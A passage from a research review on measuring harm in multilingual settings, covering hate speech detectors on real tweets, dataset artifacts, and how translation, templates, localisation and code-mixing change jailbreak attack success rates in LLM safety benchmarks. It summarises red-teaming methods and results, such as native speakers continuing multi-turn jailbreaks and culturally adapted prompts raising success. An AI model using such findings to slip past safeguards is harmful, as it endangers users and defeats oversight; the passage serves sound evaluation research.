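| IMSyPP | 65.9 | 21.7 | 0.6 |

(The paper gives two figures for Perspective on the academic data, 58.9% in the main results and 52.9% in the appendix.)

Facebook's detector had a nearly perfect score on HateCheck but ranked only fifth on a random sample of real tweets. BERTweet ranked fifth on HateCheck and second on the real tweets. The detectors' rankings on HateCheck and on the academic data each have a rank correlation of about 0.5 with their ranking on the real tweets, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. Some of the disagreement is probably noise, since the margins of error for Perspective, BERTweet and DehateBERT on the real tweets overlap widely. But the margins for Perspective and Facebook's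 detector do not overlap.

Surprisingly, the detector with the highest HateCheck score also had the highest score on real tweets in five of the six languages that HateCheck covers, all but English. The detector with the highest score on academic datasets did so in only three of eight languages, or four with the higher figure for Perspective in English. In Indonesian, for instance, DehateBERT scored 90.2% on academic data and Perspective scored 65.5%, but on real tweets DehateBERT scored 3.5% and Perspective 11.1%. The academic data pool all the existing datasets for a language, so DehateBERT may have been tested partly on posts it was trained on.

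HateCheck, the most artificial test and the one with the most inflated scores, was therefore the better predictor of which detector would perform best. This is weak evidence, because Perspective won in four of the five languages where HateCheck correctly predicted the best detector, and the German result was nearly a tie. But it is a good reason not to dismiss a constructed test for its wording alone.

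The developer in the running example has one model and several languages, so the order of languages matters more than the order of detectors. The academic datasets did not help predict that order. Perspective's English score was among the top three of the eight languages on academic data but second to last on real tweets, while French rose from fifth to first. HateCheck came closer to the real order, but its scores for Perspective spanned only seven points, from 89.6% in Arabic to 96.9% in French, while the scores on real tweets ranged from 10.1% in English to 37.7% in French. A developer could not have guessed from the English HateCheck score of 95.1% that English would be the worst of the six languages on real tweets. Differences in prevalence also affect the order on real tweets, so it doesn't purely reflect how well Perspective handles each language.

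The order held almost perfectly in a Nigerian study. Tonneau, Quinta de Castro and colleagues collected 2.2 billion tweets from users who gave a location in Nigeria. About 77% were in English and 7% in Nigerian Pidgin, with smaller shares in Hausa, Yoruba and a mix of English and Pidgin. They labelled a random sample of 30,000 tweets and found 49 hateful ones, or 0.16%. For training, they labelled about 4,000 other tweets, which they had found by searching for keywords or using a model to select likely hate. Between a quarter and a third of those were hateful.

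They then trained thirteen language models on this set. The models' average precision had a mean of 73.75% on held-out tweets from the same set, 81.88% on a set of high-scoring tweets, half of them hateful, and 20.92% on the random sample, where the best model reached 34%. But the models ranked in nearly the same order on the held-out tweets as on the random sample, with a rank correlation of about 0.99.

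The likely reason is that the thirteen models differed only in the base model. All were trained on the same examples with the same definition of hate, so they shared any faults in the training set. Detectors trained on other datasets did much worse. One, trained on the American dataset HateXplain, scored 84.2% on held-out posts from that dataset but 0.6% on random Nigerian tweets. It gave very high scores to a common Hausa greeting because one of the words has the same spelling as an antisemitic slur in American English. By analogy, a benchmark may be more trustworthy for comparing two versions of one chatbot than for comparing chatbots from different companies, though the detector results don't show this directly.

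### How searching for abuse shapes a dataset

When hate is rare, annotators must label many randomly sampled posts to find a few hateful ones. Researchers have usually searched for tweets that contain certain keywords, or chosen topics that attract abuse, and then labelled what they found. This finds more hate per hour of work, but it creates dataset artifacts, because the search words and topics become clues to the label.

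Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Kleinbauer (2019), in *Detection of Abusive Language*, examined a widely used Twitter dataset that Waseem and Hovy had published in 2016. Many of its abusive tweets were sexist remarks about women as football commentators, so the words most strongly associated with abuse included inoffensive ones such as "commentator", "football" and "announcer". In a comparable dataset with nearly random sampling, the top words were mostly swear words and slurs.

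To see what a detector would learn from this, Wiegand and colleagues trained one on the Waseem and Hovy data and ran it on 500 random new tweets that mentioned football or sport. It flagged 70% as abusive, but a manual check showed that at most 5% were. They also found that two accounts had written more than 70% of the sexist tweets in the dataset and one had written 99% of the racist ones, so a detector could score well on the dataset by learning how three people write.

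Testing on another dataset exposes this problem, which an ordinary test misses because its posts come from the same search as the training posts. The detector's F1 score, which combines precision and recall (the share of abuse found), was 80.5 on its own dataset and between 53.0 and 61.7 on five others.

Such drops can have other causes. *xList-Hate* (2026), which reviews earlier work, attributes them to dataset artifacts and uneven sampling, but also to datasets that define hate differently. Differences between websites could matter too, but a change of website alone had little effect in one test. Wiegand and colleagues tested detectors trained on two datasets with nearly random sampling, one from Wikipedia and one from Twitter, and found that each lost only about three points on the other's data.

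A dataset built only from keyword searches can also miss nearly all the hateful posts on a platform. In the Nigerian study, 94% of the hateful tweets in the random sample contained none of the keywords that the researchers had used to find training examples, compared with 7.5% in the keyword sample.

In *An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection*, Rahman, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2021) used several models to pick likely hate from a large random collection of tweets, without any keyword filter, and then had people label the picks. A detector built on the language model BERT found 65 of the 119 hateful test tweets that contained a word from standard lists of slurs and swear words, but only 4 of the 15 that did not. Fifteen tweets are too few for a precise estimate. Still, the rarity of hate can't explain the lower detection rate, as it could a drop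 in average precision, because the rate is calculated only from hateful tweets.

That makes it the closest parallel in this literature to an ASR, which counts only harmful prompts. It also suggests that a translated benchmark could mislead if its prompts name the harm in plain dictionary words. Those requests are the easiest for a chatbot to recognise, and real users may phrase theirs differently.

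### What the detectors got wrong on real tweets

Tonneau, Liu and colleagues found that offensive tweets caused much of the detectors' poor performance in HateDay. Among the 50 highest-scoring tweets for each language or country, 32.3% on average were offensive but not hateful. In Arabic, English, Portuguese and the American and Kenyan samples, offensive tweets outnumbered hateful ones among these top-scoring tweets. Offensive tweets share swear words and insults with hateful ones and are far more common, from 2.5 times as common in French to 19 times in Portuguese. Detectors also gave high scores to tweets that quoted hate speech to criticise it, and to replies that nobody could judge without the rest of the conversation.

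A second cause was a mismatch between the targets of hate in academic datasets and those in real tweets. Political groups were among the most common targets in HateDay and were the target of 66% of the hate in German, but academic datasets have mostly covered other targets. Detectors missed political hate more often than other kinds in ten of the twelve samples. Detection was better where the targets in academic datasets and real tweets matched more closely (a correlation of 0.76). It was not better in languages with more labelled posts. English had 590,000 labelled posts and a best score of 10.1% on real tweets, while French had 18,000 and a best score of 37.7%.

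The correlation rests on only twelve data points, and differences in the prevalence of hate make it harder to interpret. India had the highest average precision, 42.9%, but also the highest prevalence, which raises average precision by itself. Still, a developer with a translated benchmark has good reason to compare the mix of harms it inherited from the original with what people ask about in the target country before adding more prompts.

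Scores also varied by language. The best detector averaged 23.1% in the five European languages and 9.3% in Arabic, Indonesian and Turkish, although the score in English was slightly lower than in Arabic or Indonesian. Perspective scored 6.5% in Turkish, which it did not officially support. Labels can also be unfair to speakers of particular dialects, which biases the score even on a random sample.

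In Nigeria, a detector trained on local tweets scored 30.9% and Perspective 8.6%. The local detector had an advantage because its makers had used a definition of hate similar to the test's, but the gap is large for a country where most tweets are in English. A score for "English" may be a poor guide to how a system handles English as Nigerians write it. A single English score is likely to have the same problem for a product that will also serve Singlish speakers.

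### Newer language models on the same tweets

HateDay tested small language models that were available in 2024, and its scoring method also put them at a disadvantage. It asked each model three times whether a tweet was hateful and used the share of "hateful" answers as the score. The score could take only four values, so thousands of tweets were tied and could not be ranked against each other. The paper's finding that specialised detectors beat prompted language models is therefore less secure.

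*The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues, 2026) studied the same day of Twitter as HateDay, with 540,000 labelled tweets and a far more capable model, OpenAI's GPT-5.1. For each language or country, the sample included 30,000 random tweets and 15,000 chosen in proportion to the likes, replies and shares they received. The two studies share several authors, the platform and the day, so the new one checks the earlier result with more data but is not an independent replication.

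The best specialised detector in each language had an average precision ranging from 2% in Turkish to 31% in French. The mean was about 15%, close to the 18% in HateDay. GPT-5.1 found a large share of the hateful tweets only by also flagging a great many harmless ones. The researchers conclude that no system they tested could moderate hate without human review.

This test may also understate what GPT-5.1 can do. The model had to answer yes or no, so nobody could set a stricter threshold to reduce false alarms. Under its instructions, "subtle or implicit negativity" toward a group also counted as hate, while the human annotators looked for direct attacks and incitement, so some of the false alarms may reflect the instructions rather than the model's ability. Having the model give finely graded scores under the annotators' rules would settle this.

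Human labels also limit any detector's score, because even a perfect detector could not fully match labels that annotators disagree on. In one analysis of 423 tweets labeled "hateful", the rare class, all three annotators had independently chosen that label for only 103.

The new study also shows how much a measured rate depends on the definition of hateful content. It followed Twitter's policy, which covered attacks on groups such as races, religions and genders, and found that an average of 0.29% of tweets were hateful across the eight languages. HateDay also counted attacks on political groups and found an average of 0.7% across its languages and countries. Both figures describe the same day on Twitter, so a developer who uses another study's rate of harm also has to use its definition.

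Even a random sample of posts does not measure how much hate people see. About two thirds of the hateful tweets had no likes, replies or shares ten minutes after posting, while the most popular 11% received 80% of all the engagement with hate. Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues therefore simulated moderators who started with popular tweets that the detectors had scored highly. For all eight languages together, preventing 80% of the engagement with hate cost about half as much as reviewing 80% of the hateful tweets. These were the same detectors that had scored poorly on average precision, but they still placed half of all hateful tweets in the top 3.2% of their rankings, which was enough for moderators to use the rankings to decide where to look first.

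## How translation, templates and localisation change a test prompt

A chatbot's attack success rate (ASR), like a hate speech detector's score, depends on the test text. In a multilingual benchmark, that text has usually changed several times before any model receives it. It is translated from English, and a template or local detail may also replace part of what a prompt asks for.

Suppose an English benchmark contains a chatty request for help with a phishing scam that impersonates the US tax agency, and a developer translates the request into Hindi for Indian users. The table uses invented examples to show what can change and how to check for it.

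| What can change | What might happen to the scam request | A check |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning | "Phishing" becomes a word for catching fish | A native speaker reads only the translation and explains what it asks for |
| Severity | A vague request becomes a specific one, or a slur becomes a mild insult | Bilingual speakers rate the harm of both versions on one scale |
| Register (level of formality) | Chatty English becomes the Hindi of a government letter | A native speaker retypes the request as they would send it, and the developer tests both |
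| Cultural reference | The tax agency stays American | Native speakers mark foreign people, laws and institutions |
| Label | The prompt is still filed as "harmful, fraud", whatever it now asks for | Native speakers label the translation afresh, without seeing the English label |

The reviewers should speak the language as the intended users do, because a Hindi translator may approve a sentence that no Hinglish speaker would type.

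Benign twins, which are harmless requests worded almost the same as harmful ones, help to interpret the scores. If a model refuses both, its low ASR may only reflect a general reluctance in that language. If it answers both with nonsense, the test has measured how well the model knows the language. *Minionese* (2026), for example, includes such pairs. It also tests prompts that were machine-translated, translated back and translated again, to see whether the traces this leaves affect refusals.

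Gaikwad encountered the second problem with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which reproduced English song lyrics on request but not Yoruba ones, because it could not write fluent Yoruba lyrics of any kind. He therefore left the copyright prompts out of his results. A benign twin prompt for an original Yoruba song would have exposed the same weakness.

### Machine translation and native speakers

Marx and Dunaiski (2026), in *Multilingual Jailbreaking of LLMs Using Low-Resource Languages*, compared machine translation with the work of native speakers. They started with 537 English conversations in which people had coaxed a model into an unsafe answer over several turns. They used Google Translate to translate the messages into four African languages and back, and kept the 55 conversations that were best preserved. They then sent the translated messages, in a fixed order, to seven commercial models.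 In a second round, native speakers corrected the first message of a conversation, sent it, and continued in their own words for up to ten messages. The table gives the share of conversations that ended in an unsafe answer.

| Language | Fixed messages | Native speakers | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| English (not translated) | 72.7% | 88.1% | +15.3 |
| Afrikaans | 69.4% | 89.4% | +20.0 |
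| Kiswahili | 62.3% | 63.3% | +1.0 |
| isiZulu | 49.1% | 61.7% | +12.7 |
| isiXhosa | 45.7% | 58.0% | +12.3 |

Overall, the rate rose from 59.8% to 75.8%, though the paper's conclusion gives 59.5% and 77.1%. Marx and Dunaiski conclude that translation quality is the critical factor in whether these attacks work.

The English results are a good reason to doubt this. Nobody translated those conversations, yet the rate rose by 15.3 points when people took over, more than the average rise of 11.5 points in the other four languages. People can abandon a failing approach and try another, which isn't possible with a fixed list of messages. Skill matters too, since the success rates of individual isiZulu speakers ranged from 29% to 79%.

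The two rounds differed in other ways too. The native speakers tested only three of the seven models, and the four they skipped included Claude 3.5 Haiku, generally the most resistant. The rates for the fixed messages evidently pool all seven, because only that assumption gives whole numbers of conversations (280 of 385 in English, for example). The native speakers also decided for themselves when an answer was harmful. The 75.8% gives some languages extra weight, since a plain average of the five human rates is 72.1%.

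A cleaner experiment would have native speakers correct every message without seeing any replies, and would then send the original and corrected versions to the same models. The difference between the replies would measure the effect of translation quality alone.

Bad translation clearly made some replies worse. Models gave more irrelevant or garbled replies in isiXhosa and isiZulu, which had the worst translations, and Marx and Dunaiski reasonably suspect that the low rates of harmful replies in these languages reflect confusion instead of better safeguards. They did not count garbled replies as harmful, so confusion lowered the rate. A judge that only looks for refusal phrases would have counted them as harmful, so whether translation errors raise or lower the measured rate can depend on the judge.

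As an easier check on translation, Gaikwad compared the output of two translation programs and kept only the prompts on which they agreed at least modestly. This changed the rate for each language by at most 2.4 points, which is small compared with the gap he had found between English and the other languages. But both programs can make the same mistake, such as turning casual English into stiff Yoruba.

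Even after human correction, translated prompts can get more unsafe answers than the English originals, at least when another language model is the judge. In *Lost in Translation?*, Shukla, Sharma and colleagues (2026) machine-translated 280 English prompts into five Indian languages and had student reviewers fluent in each language correct them. Averaged over three models, the attack success rate was 4.7% in English, 6.1% in Hindi, about 10% in Marathi and Assamese, and over 21% in Gujarati and Kannada.

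Shukla and colleagues also report that structured attacks lost less of their effectiveness in translation than requests based on real-world situations. This is hard to interpret, because the real-world requests came from a benchmark designed for prompts with images, and models often answered them with irrelevant or invented material. About half or more of all replies were neither refusals nor harmful answers. That share was 56% in English, the same as in Gujarati and higher than in Hindi, although they describe the problem as a breakdown outside English.

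### Whether a translation stays as toxic

Severity is harder to check than meaning, because a translation can be accurate in meaning and still be ruder or milder than the original. Jain, Kumar and colleagues (2024) made an early large comparison with *PolygloToxicityPrompts*, a collection of 425,000 text passages in 17 languages. They took most of the passages from web pages and measured how toxic models' continuations of them were. They found very little toxic text in nine of the languages, partly because the makers of one source had already removed pages with swear words, so they added about 70,000 machine translations of toxic passages.

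The Perspective API's toxicity scores for the originals and the translations had a correlation of 0.725. Jain and colleagues took this as a sign that a small amount of translated data need not be a problem, which seems fair for a collection in which translations make up about a sixth of the prompts. The correlation is less reassuring for a fully translated benchmark, because the original scores account for only about half of the variation in the translated ones (0.725² ≈ 0.53).

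Some of the rest may come from the detector, which does not work equally well in every language. Selecting toxic passages also narrowed the range of scores, which may have lowered the correlation. The correlation can also be high when severity has changed a lot. If every translation lost 0.2 points on a toxicity scale from 0 to 1, the correlation would be perfect, but the translated benchmark would be much milder than the original. A developer should therefore check the average change in severity as well as the correlation, and have native speakers judge a sample.

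Jain and colleagues also compared their web passages with RTP-LX, a set of English prompts that people had translated with attention to culture, and with a machine-translated sample of WildChat conversations. The web passages drew the most toxic continuations from the multilingual models the researchers tested.

This doesn't show that natural text is more dangerous than translated text, because the researchers sampled equal numbers of web documents from four levels of toxicity, which made toxic text far more common than on the web at large. The passages were also long, at about 400 tokens (word pieces), and Jain and colleagues suggest length as one reason for the difference from RTP-LX. They also suggest that developers had trained models to handle the kinds of things users type, which would make WildChat prompts less effective. A developer forecasting harm in a chatbot should want text that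 is natural for a chat, and few people send a chatbot an angry passage from a web page and ask it to continue.

### How a template turns one request into many

Templates avoid some of the awkwardness of translating a whole prompt. The largest recent example is MSafeTemp, the dataset that Neuwinger and colleagues built and used for the comparison of English and translated prompts. They started with 200 requests from HarmBench, an English benchmark, and 2,500 prompts from WildGuardMix, a safety training set. The HarmBench requests are short and direct, while nearly all the WildGuardMix prompts use a disguise such as a role play. The pipeline has five steps:

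1. A language model finds the words or short phrases that make a prompt harmful and replaces them with labelled blanks, or slots, such as "illicit substance". A second model, acting as judge, checks that the template still makes sense.
2. The first model translates the text around the slots. The judge checks the translation, and the first model repairs only the parts that fail. It also writes two paraphrases, which gives three templates per request and language.
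3. The model fills each template in five ways, directly in the target language. A judge checks that the result is harmful, fluent, coherent and faithful to the original framing.
4. The model fills the same templates with harmless words to make benign twins.
5. For a smaller localised set, the model fills slots from a list of local groups, organisations, events and ideas, and may reword the prompt around them.

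A model that refuses to translate a harmful prompt will usually translate a template with blanks in it. Using a template also removes many of the American references that a translation would keep. But the refilled prompt may no longer contain the same request. In one German example, a request about bullying a classmate became one about harassing a football referee.

Benign twins were harder to make than harmful prompts, because a sentence built around a crime often stays suspicious even after its incriminating words are replaced. The judge rejected about 1% of the harmful fills but 39% of the candidate twins based on HarmBench, and about three quarters of those rejected twins were still unsafe.

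The table shows the attack success rate (ASR, %) for attacks on five open models. The "English" columns show results for the original prompts, and the other columns average results over many languages.

| Model | HarmBench: English | Translated | Localised | WildGuardMix: English | Translated | Localised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3.1-32B | 0.0 | 13.7 | 11.9 | 2.8 | 10.7 | 10.8 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 13.0 | 5.3 | 2.6 | 6.7 | 5.6 | 4.5 |
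| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 6.5 | 4.2 | 2.5 | 0.8 | 3.2 | 1.3 |
| Apertus-8B | 8.5 | 10.1 | 12.2 | 4.3 | 10.5 | 8.7 |

On the HarmBench requests, Olmo never failed in English but failed on about one in seven translated prompts. Llama failed more than twice as often in English as in translation. Qwen almost never failed in any version. A developer with only the English scores would have ranked Olmo first and Llama last, even though Llama did much better than Olmo on the translated prompts.

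The effect of translation also depends on which English prompts are translated. Translation raised Gemma's ASR fourfold on WildGuardMix but seemed to lower it on HarmBench, although with only 200 English requests the HarmBench drop could be noise. Llama's drop on HarmBench, from 13% (26 of 200) in English to 5.3% in translation, is less likely to be noise, because the 95% confidence interval for the English rate is about 9% to 18%.

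Not all of these differences come from language. The English columns use the original prompts, while the translated prompts have new words in the slots. MSafeTemp also contains English templates with refilled slots, and comparing those with the translations would separate the effect of the new words from that of the new language. Wording alone can also change how often models answer unsafely. On WildGuardMix, all seven models that Neuwinger and colleagues compared gave more unsafe answers to paraphrased templates than to the main translation, by up to 3.7 points, but there was no such pattern on HarmBench.

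### Two hundred requests remain two hundred requests

The 200 HarmBench requests became 216,486 prompts in 60 languages, a number that makes the results look more precise than they are. Fifteen versions of a request in one language share a topic and most of their wording, so a model that answers one unsafely is more likely to answer the others unsafely too. Testing all 15 therefore reveals less about the model than testing 15 unrelated requests would.

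A standard formula from survey research estimates how many independent prompts would be as informative:

effective number = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here n is the total number of prompts, m is the number of versions of each request, and ρ is the correlation between the outcomes of two versions of the same request. Each version counts as a new request if ρ is 0, while all versions of a request together count as only one if ρ is 1.

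If 200 requests each have 15 versions in one language and ρ is 0.5 (an illustrative value), the 3,000 prompts are equivalent to 3,000 / (1 + 14 × 0.5) = 375 independent ones. For an ASR of 10%, the 95% margin of error is then about ±3 points, compared with ±1 point for 3,000 independent prompts. More versions would hardly help, because the effective number of prompts can never exceed 200 / 0.5 = 400. Adding languages has a similar limit, since all 60 languages use the same 200 requests.

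The extra versions are still useful for finding weaknesses. Neuwinger and colleagues found that they missed roughly half of the templates that could produce an unsafe answer when they tried only one fill per template. A developer looking for weaknesses should try many fills, but should calculate the margin of error by resampling whole requests, with all their versions, instead of single prompts. That margin covers only the uncertainty from having a limited number of requests, not the possibility that the list as a whole differs from what Hinglish speakers ask.

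### Labels inherited from English

Neuwinger and colleagues had a language model assign a harm category to the English original of each MSafeTemp prompt, and every translation, paraphrase and refilled version kept that label. They warn that a local slur or the name of an extremist group can make a prompt more severe than its label suggests. In one Ukrainian example, the localised version of a request about online surveillance replaced a political category with an ethnic slur, so the prompt now involves hate as well as surveillance.

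Putting a prompt in the wrong category can badly distort a forecast, because the harm-rate formula weights each category by its exposure. In the WildChat figures that Yu and colleagues used, sexual content was more than 100 times as common as self-harm. If translation moves a prompt from one of these categories to the other and nobody relabels it, the weight on its result will be off by a factor of more than 100.

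A prompt can also stop being harmful altogether. Safety experts who were native or fluent speakers agreed with 91% of the "harmful" labels they checked in MSafeTemp. Suppose the other 9% of prompts really are harmless, and a model gives unsafe answers to 10 prompts in every 100. If the judge correctly treats answers to the harmless prompts as safe, the ASR on the harmful ones is 10/91, or 11%, so the reported 10% is slightly too low. But a judge that trusts the label and counts every answer as a failure would give a score of 9% to a model that refused every harmful prompt and answered every harmless one. The same labelling error can push the score in either direction. (The 91% itself is approximate, because the study covered only 11 languages with one or two raters in each.)

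Relabelling a random sample in each language would show how large the problem is. Annotators should not see the English label, since they may defer to it. Developers can also avoid inherited labels by having native speakers write the prompts, as *SEA-SafeguardBench* recommends for Southeast Asian languages, but this costs more and makes languages harder to compare.

### What happens when prompts become local

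A localised prompt replaces the American tax agency with the Indian one, or an American scam with one that Indians would recognise. Many researchers expect such prompts to get more unsafe answers, because developers have trained their models mostly on English examples of harm. Choi, Lim and Kim (2026), in *Culturally-Adapted Red-Teaming Across East and Southeast Asian Contexts*, found strong support for this in Korean, Japanese, Thai and Khmer. For each language, they translated 500 English requests directly, then used local news, laws and online discussions to write adapted versions of the same 500. They tested four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters each.

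The adapted prompts had a higher ASR in all 16 combinations of language and model, by an average of 9.3 points and a range of 2.6 to 18.6. Their ASR was also higher in 44 of 48 combinations of language and harm category. The largest exception was misinformation in Korean, where the ASR fell by 15.5 points.

Choi and colleagues attribute the difference solely to cultural context, because both versions start from the same request. But their ratings suggest that more than culture changed. They had GPT-4.1 rate each prompt for plausibility, fit with its harm category, and amount of local cultural content. The arrows in the table run from the translated to the adapted prompts.

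| Language | ASR (%) | Plausibility (0–5) | Category fit (0–5) | Cultural depth (0–3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korean | 29.1 → 38.2 | 4.22 → 4.80 | 4.17 → 4.62 | 0.04 → 1.74 |
| Japanese | 25.9 → 33.8 | 2.84 → 4.37 | 3.24 → 4.61 | 0.42 → 1.89 |
| Thai | 36.0 → 47.8 | 3.08 → 4.26 | 4.17 → 4.31 | 0.07 → 1.40 |
| Khmer | 51.6 → 60.1 | 4.49 → 4.88 | 4.32 → 4.80 | 0.15 → 2.51 |

The adapted prompts were also more plausible and fitted their categories better. In Japanese, the translated prompts for toxic language averaged 0.56 out of 5 for category fit, compared with 4.25 after adaptation. The judge counted an answer as a success only if it broke the policy for that category, so a prompt that barely belonged to the category had little chance of succeeding. The two Japanese categories with the largest improvements in fit, toxic language and sexual content, also had the largest rises in ASR.

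Thai prompts gained the least in both fit and cultural depth but had the largest rise in attack success rate (ASR). Khmer prompts gained the most depth but had a smaller rise than Thai. Better fit therefore can't fully explain the pattern, and cultural depth doesn't explain it well either. Four languages are too few for a firm conclusion, and GPT-4.1 produced both the ratings and the ASRs. Ratings by native speakers would help, as would comparing only pairs of prompts with equal plausibility and fit.

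In MSafeTemp, by contrast, Neuwinger and colleagues found that localised templates had a lower attack success rate than translated versions of the same templates for five of seven leading models on HarmBench and six of seven on WildGuardMix. When they changed only the words in the slots, local and generic versions succeeded about equally often, so the rewording around the slots may have caused much of the drop.

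Although the rates were equal, fewer than half of the requests that produced an unsafe answer in either version did so in both. In one German case, Olmo-3-7B refused all five generic versions of a request about harassment but complied with a localised one that named a real extremist movement. Localised prompts can therefore reveal new weaknesses even when they don't raise the ASR.

The two studies used different baselines, which may explain part of the disagreement. Choi and colleagues compared their adapted prompts with direct translations that kept the references from the English originals. The translated prompts in MSafeTemp already had new words in their slots, so they were less foreign before localisation began. Choi and colleagues also added material from local news and laws, while the MSafeTemp pipeline mostly swapped names and terms within fixed templates. The four models Choi and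 colleagues tested were also smaller and failed far more often to begin with.

### Varying the language and the setting separately

Most studies of localisation make it hard to tell whether a model reacts to the language or to the local details. *ROK-FORTRESS* (Lee, Maurya and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 1,235 adversarial prompts about national security and public safety, separates the two. The 670 prompts that mention particular places or institutions each have four versions, which pair English or Korean with American or Korean details. The other 565 mention nothing local and have only an English and a Korean version.

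Native Korean speakers translated the prompts, replaced institutions and places with comparable Korean ones, and translated the results back into English to check them. They were not allowed to use AI tools. Each prompt has a benign version and its own list of up to seven yes-or-no questions about what a harmful answer would contain.

The main result is a severity-weighted score, not an ASR. Each question has a weight from 1 to 3, based on how dangerous the information would be. A response's score is the total weight of the questions that a panel of judges answers "yes", divided by the total weight of all the questions. A refusal scores 0. For example, if a prompt has three questions with weights of 1, 2 and 3, a response that contains the first two kinds of harmful information scores (1 + 2)/6, or 50 on a scale of 100.

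Lee and colleagues found that writing prompts in Korean lowered the score by about 10 points on average, and using Korean details lowered it by about 4, although they had expected Korean details to get around safeguards built for American ones. Twelve of 14 models scored lower in Korean on prompts without local details, and all 14 scored lower on English prompts when the details were Korean. The language effect also appeared when they replaced the weighted score with a simple count of answers containing anything harmful, so the difference in scoring alone is unlikely to explain the disagreement with Choi and colleagues.

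Part of the drop came from models generally refusing more often in Korean. Some refused up to about twice as many of the harmless counterparts in Korean as in English. But when most models did answer, their answers were also less harmful in Korean.

Another explanation is that the attacks had lost some of their force. The writers had refined the English prompts by trying them repeatedly on American models, so the prompts may have depended on particular English phrases and American details. To test this, Lee and colleagues removed the disguises and reduced each prompt to a direct request of one or two sentences. They then measured how often models complied, which is a cruder measure than the weighted score. The average gap between English and Korean shrank to 0.9 points, and the models split into groups:

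- Five closed models, whose makers do not release the weights, still complied less often in Korean, by 4.5 points on average.
- Five open models from American, Chinese and French companies complied more often in Korean, by 6.0 points on average.
- Two of the four Korean models complied much less often in Korean, and the other two showed almost no difference.

For the open models, the direction of the language gap depended on whether the request was disguised. This fits with carefully tuned attacks working less well after translation. The same effect may also have affected the conversations that Marx and Dunaiski translated, which people had kept because they worked in English. But translation does not always weaken disguised prompts. Nearly all the WildGuardMix prompts are disguised, and several models in MSafeTemp failed on them far more often after translation. Those prompts came from a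 general collection, so they may have been less finely tuned to particular models.

The test with direct requests explains the effect of language better than the effect of local details. Choi and colleagues kept the language the same and found that local content raised the ASR, while in *ROK-FORTRESS* local details lowered the score even in English. Lee and colleagues note that their prompts cover a narrower set of dangers and swap names while keeping the original intent. The localised prompts in MSafeTemp also mostly swap names within a fixed frame, and they tended to get fewer unsafe answers. Perhaps swapping names weakens a prompt slightly, while building a request from local events produces one that models have not learned to refuse. The three studies used different models and topics, so they can only suggest this explanation. An experiment could test it by making both kinds of prompt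 from the same requests and sending them to the same models.

### Why no correction factor would work

A developer can't reliably correct a translated score by a standard amount, because the effect of localisation differs between tests. In the tests by Choi and colleagues, Gemma-3-12B's ASR rose from 15.6% on translated Khmer prompts to 34.2% on adapted ones, a factor of about 2.2. On the HarmBench part of MSafeTemp, Llama's ASR fell from 5.3% to 2.6%, a factor of about 0.5. If the developer's model had an ASR of 12% on translated prompts, these factors would give estimates of 26% and 6% on localised ones. In the earlier illustrative example, the forecast for Hinglish would then range from 6 to 26 unsafe answers per 100,000 conversations, and neither factor came from Hinglish prompts or from the developer's own model.

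Translated scores are also hard to estimate from English ones. Multiplying by a common factor fails because Llama's HarmBench score would need a factor of 0.4, while Olmo's rose from 0% to 13.7%, which no factor can produce. Adding a fixed number of points also fails, because Olmo's score went up and Llama's went down.

The error changes direction with the model, the language, the kind of request and how it was rewritten, so averaging the published correction factors would not solve the problem. To estimate the error for its own case, the developer could collect natural Hinglish requests, have Hinglish speakers label them, and test its model on both these and the benchmark prompts. That test would directly measure the failure rate on natural requests, so the developer would no longer need a correction factor.

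## Artificial language mixing and the way people mix languages

A developer without natural Hinglish requests may generate some with a language model, which can mix Hindi and English in seconds. Several safety benchmarks already contain machine-mixed prompts, and they report large effects on attack success rates (ASRs). But if programs mix languages in ways that people don't, those effects poorly predict what Hinglish speakers will experience.

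### How bilingual people switch

A bilingual writer can change language at several points, as these invented examples show:

- between turns, by asking one question in Hindi and the next in English
- between sentences, as in "Mujhe neend nahi aati. What should I do?" (the first sentence means "I can't sleep")
- within a sentence, as in "Mera laptop slow ho gaya hai" ("My laptop has become slow")
- within a word, as in "nag-download" ("downloaded"), which puts a Tagalog prefix on an English verb

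The last example is Taglish, a mixture of Tagalog and English. *Batayan* (2025), a benchmark for Filipino, cites the argument that Taglish is the Philippines' real common language.

When people switch languages within a sentence, one language usually supplies the grammar, and linguists call it the matrix language. In the laptop sentence, the matrix language is Hindi, which provides the word order and the verb, while English provides two words. *Strategies of Code-switching in Human-Machine Dialogs* (Geckt, Fricke and Wintner, 2025) distinguishes this pattern, called insertion, from alternation, where longer stretches of the two languages follow each other.

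Bilingual people follow patterns when they switch languages. Spanish speakers in the United States often say "el spoon", with the masculine article, even though the Spanish word for spoon is feminine. They sometimes say "la spoon", but they don't say "la fork", because the Spanish word for fork is masculine. Geckt and colleagues had bilingual people exchange directions on a map with a chatbot that mixed Spanish and English. When the bot switched at random or used forms like "la fork", people enjoyed the task less and did worse at it.

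Spelling also varies, because many people write Hindi or Arabic in Latin letters with no agreed standard. *Towards Sub-Word Level Compositions for Sentiment Analysis of Hindi-English Code Mixed Text* (2016) gives the example "bhut bdiya" ("very good"), which others would spell "bahut badhiya". Some writers use both Latin and native script in one sentence. *COMI-LINGUA* (2025), a large collection of natural Hinglish, includes text in both scripts. Habits also differ between countries that share a language. *Romanized Arabic Across Dialects* (2026) surveyed the use of Arabizi (Arabic written in Latin letters) in five countries and found that Algerians and Egyptians held similar views of it but used it very differently.

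### Up to ten languages in one query

Yoo, Yang and Lee (2024) built a test called CSRT from the 315 MultiJail prompts in *Code-Switching Red-Teaming*. They gave GPT-4o each prompt in ten languages and asked it to write one query that mixed them. The queries contain 7.83 languages on average. English makes up the largest share of the tokens (20.9%), and languages such as Thai, Swahili and Javanese make up roughly a tenth or less each.

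Yoo and colleagues report that mixed-language prompts produced 46.7% more successful attacks than English prompts, but their main results show a larger effect. Averaged over the six models in those results, the attack success rate more than doubled, from 14.2% in English to 30.4% with mixing. The relative rise was at least 90% for each model. The 46.7% may come from a different set of models, since the study tested ten. It may also be a mistake, because 46.7% is the attack success rate of Qwen 1.5 7B on the mixed queries.

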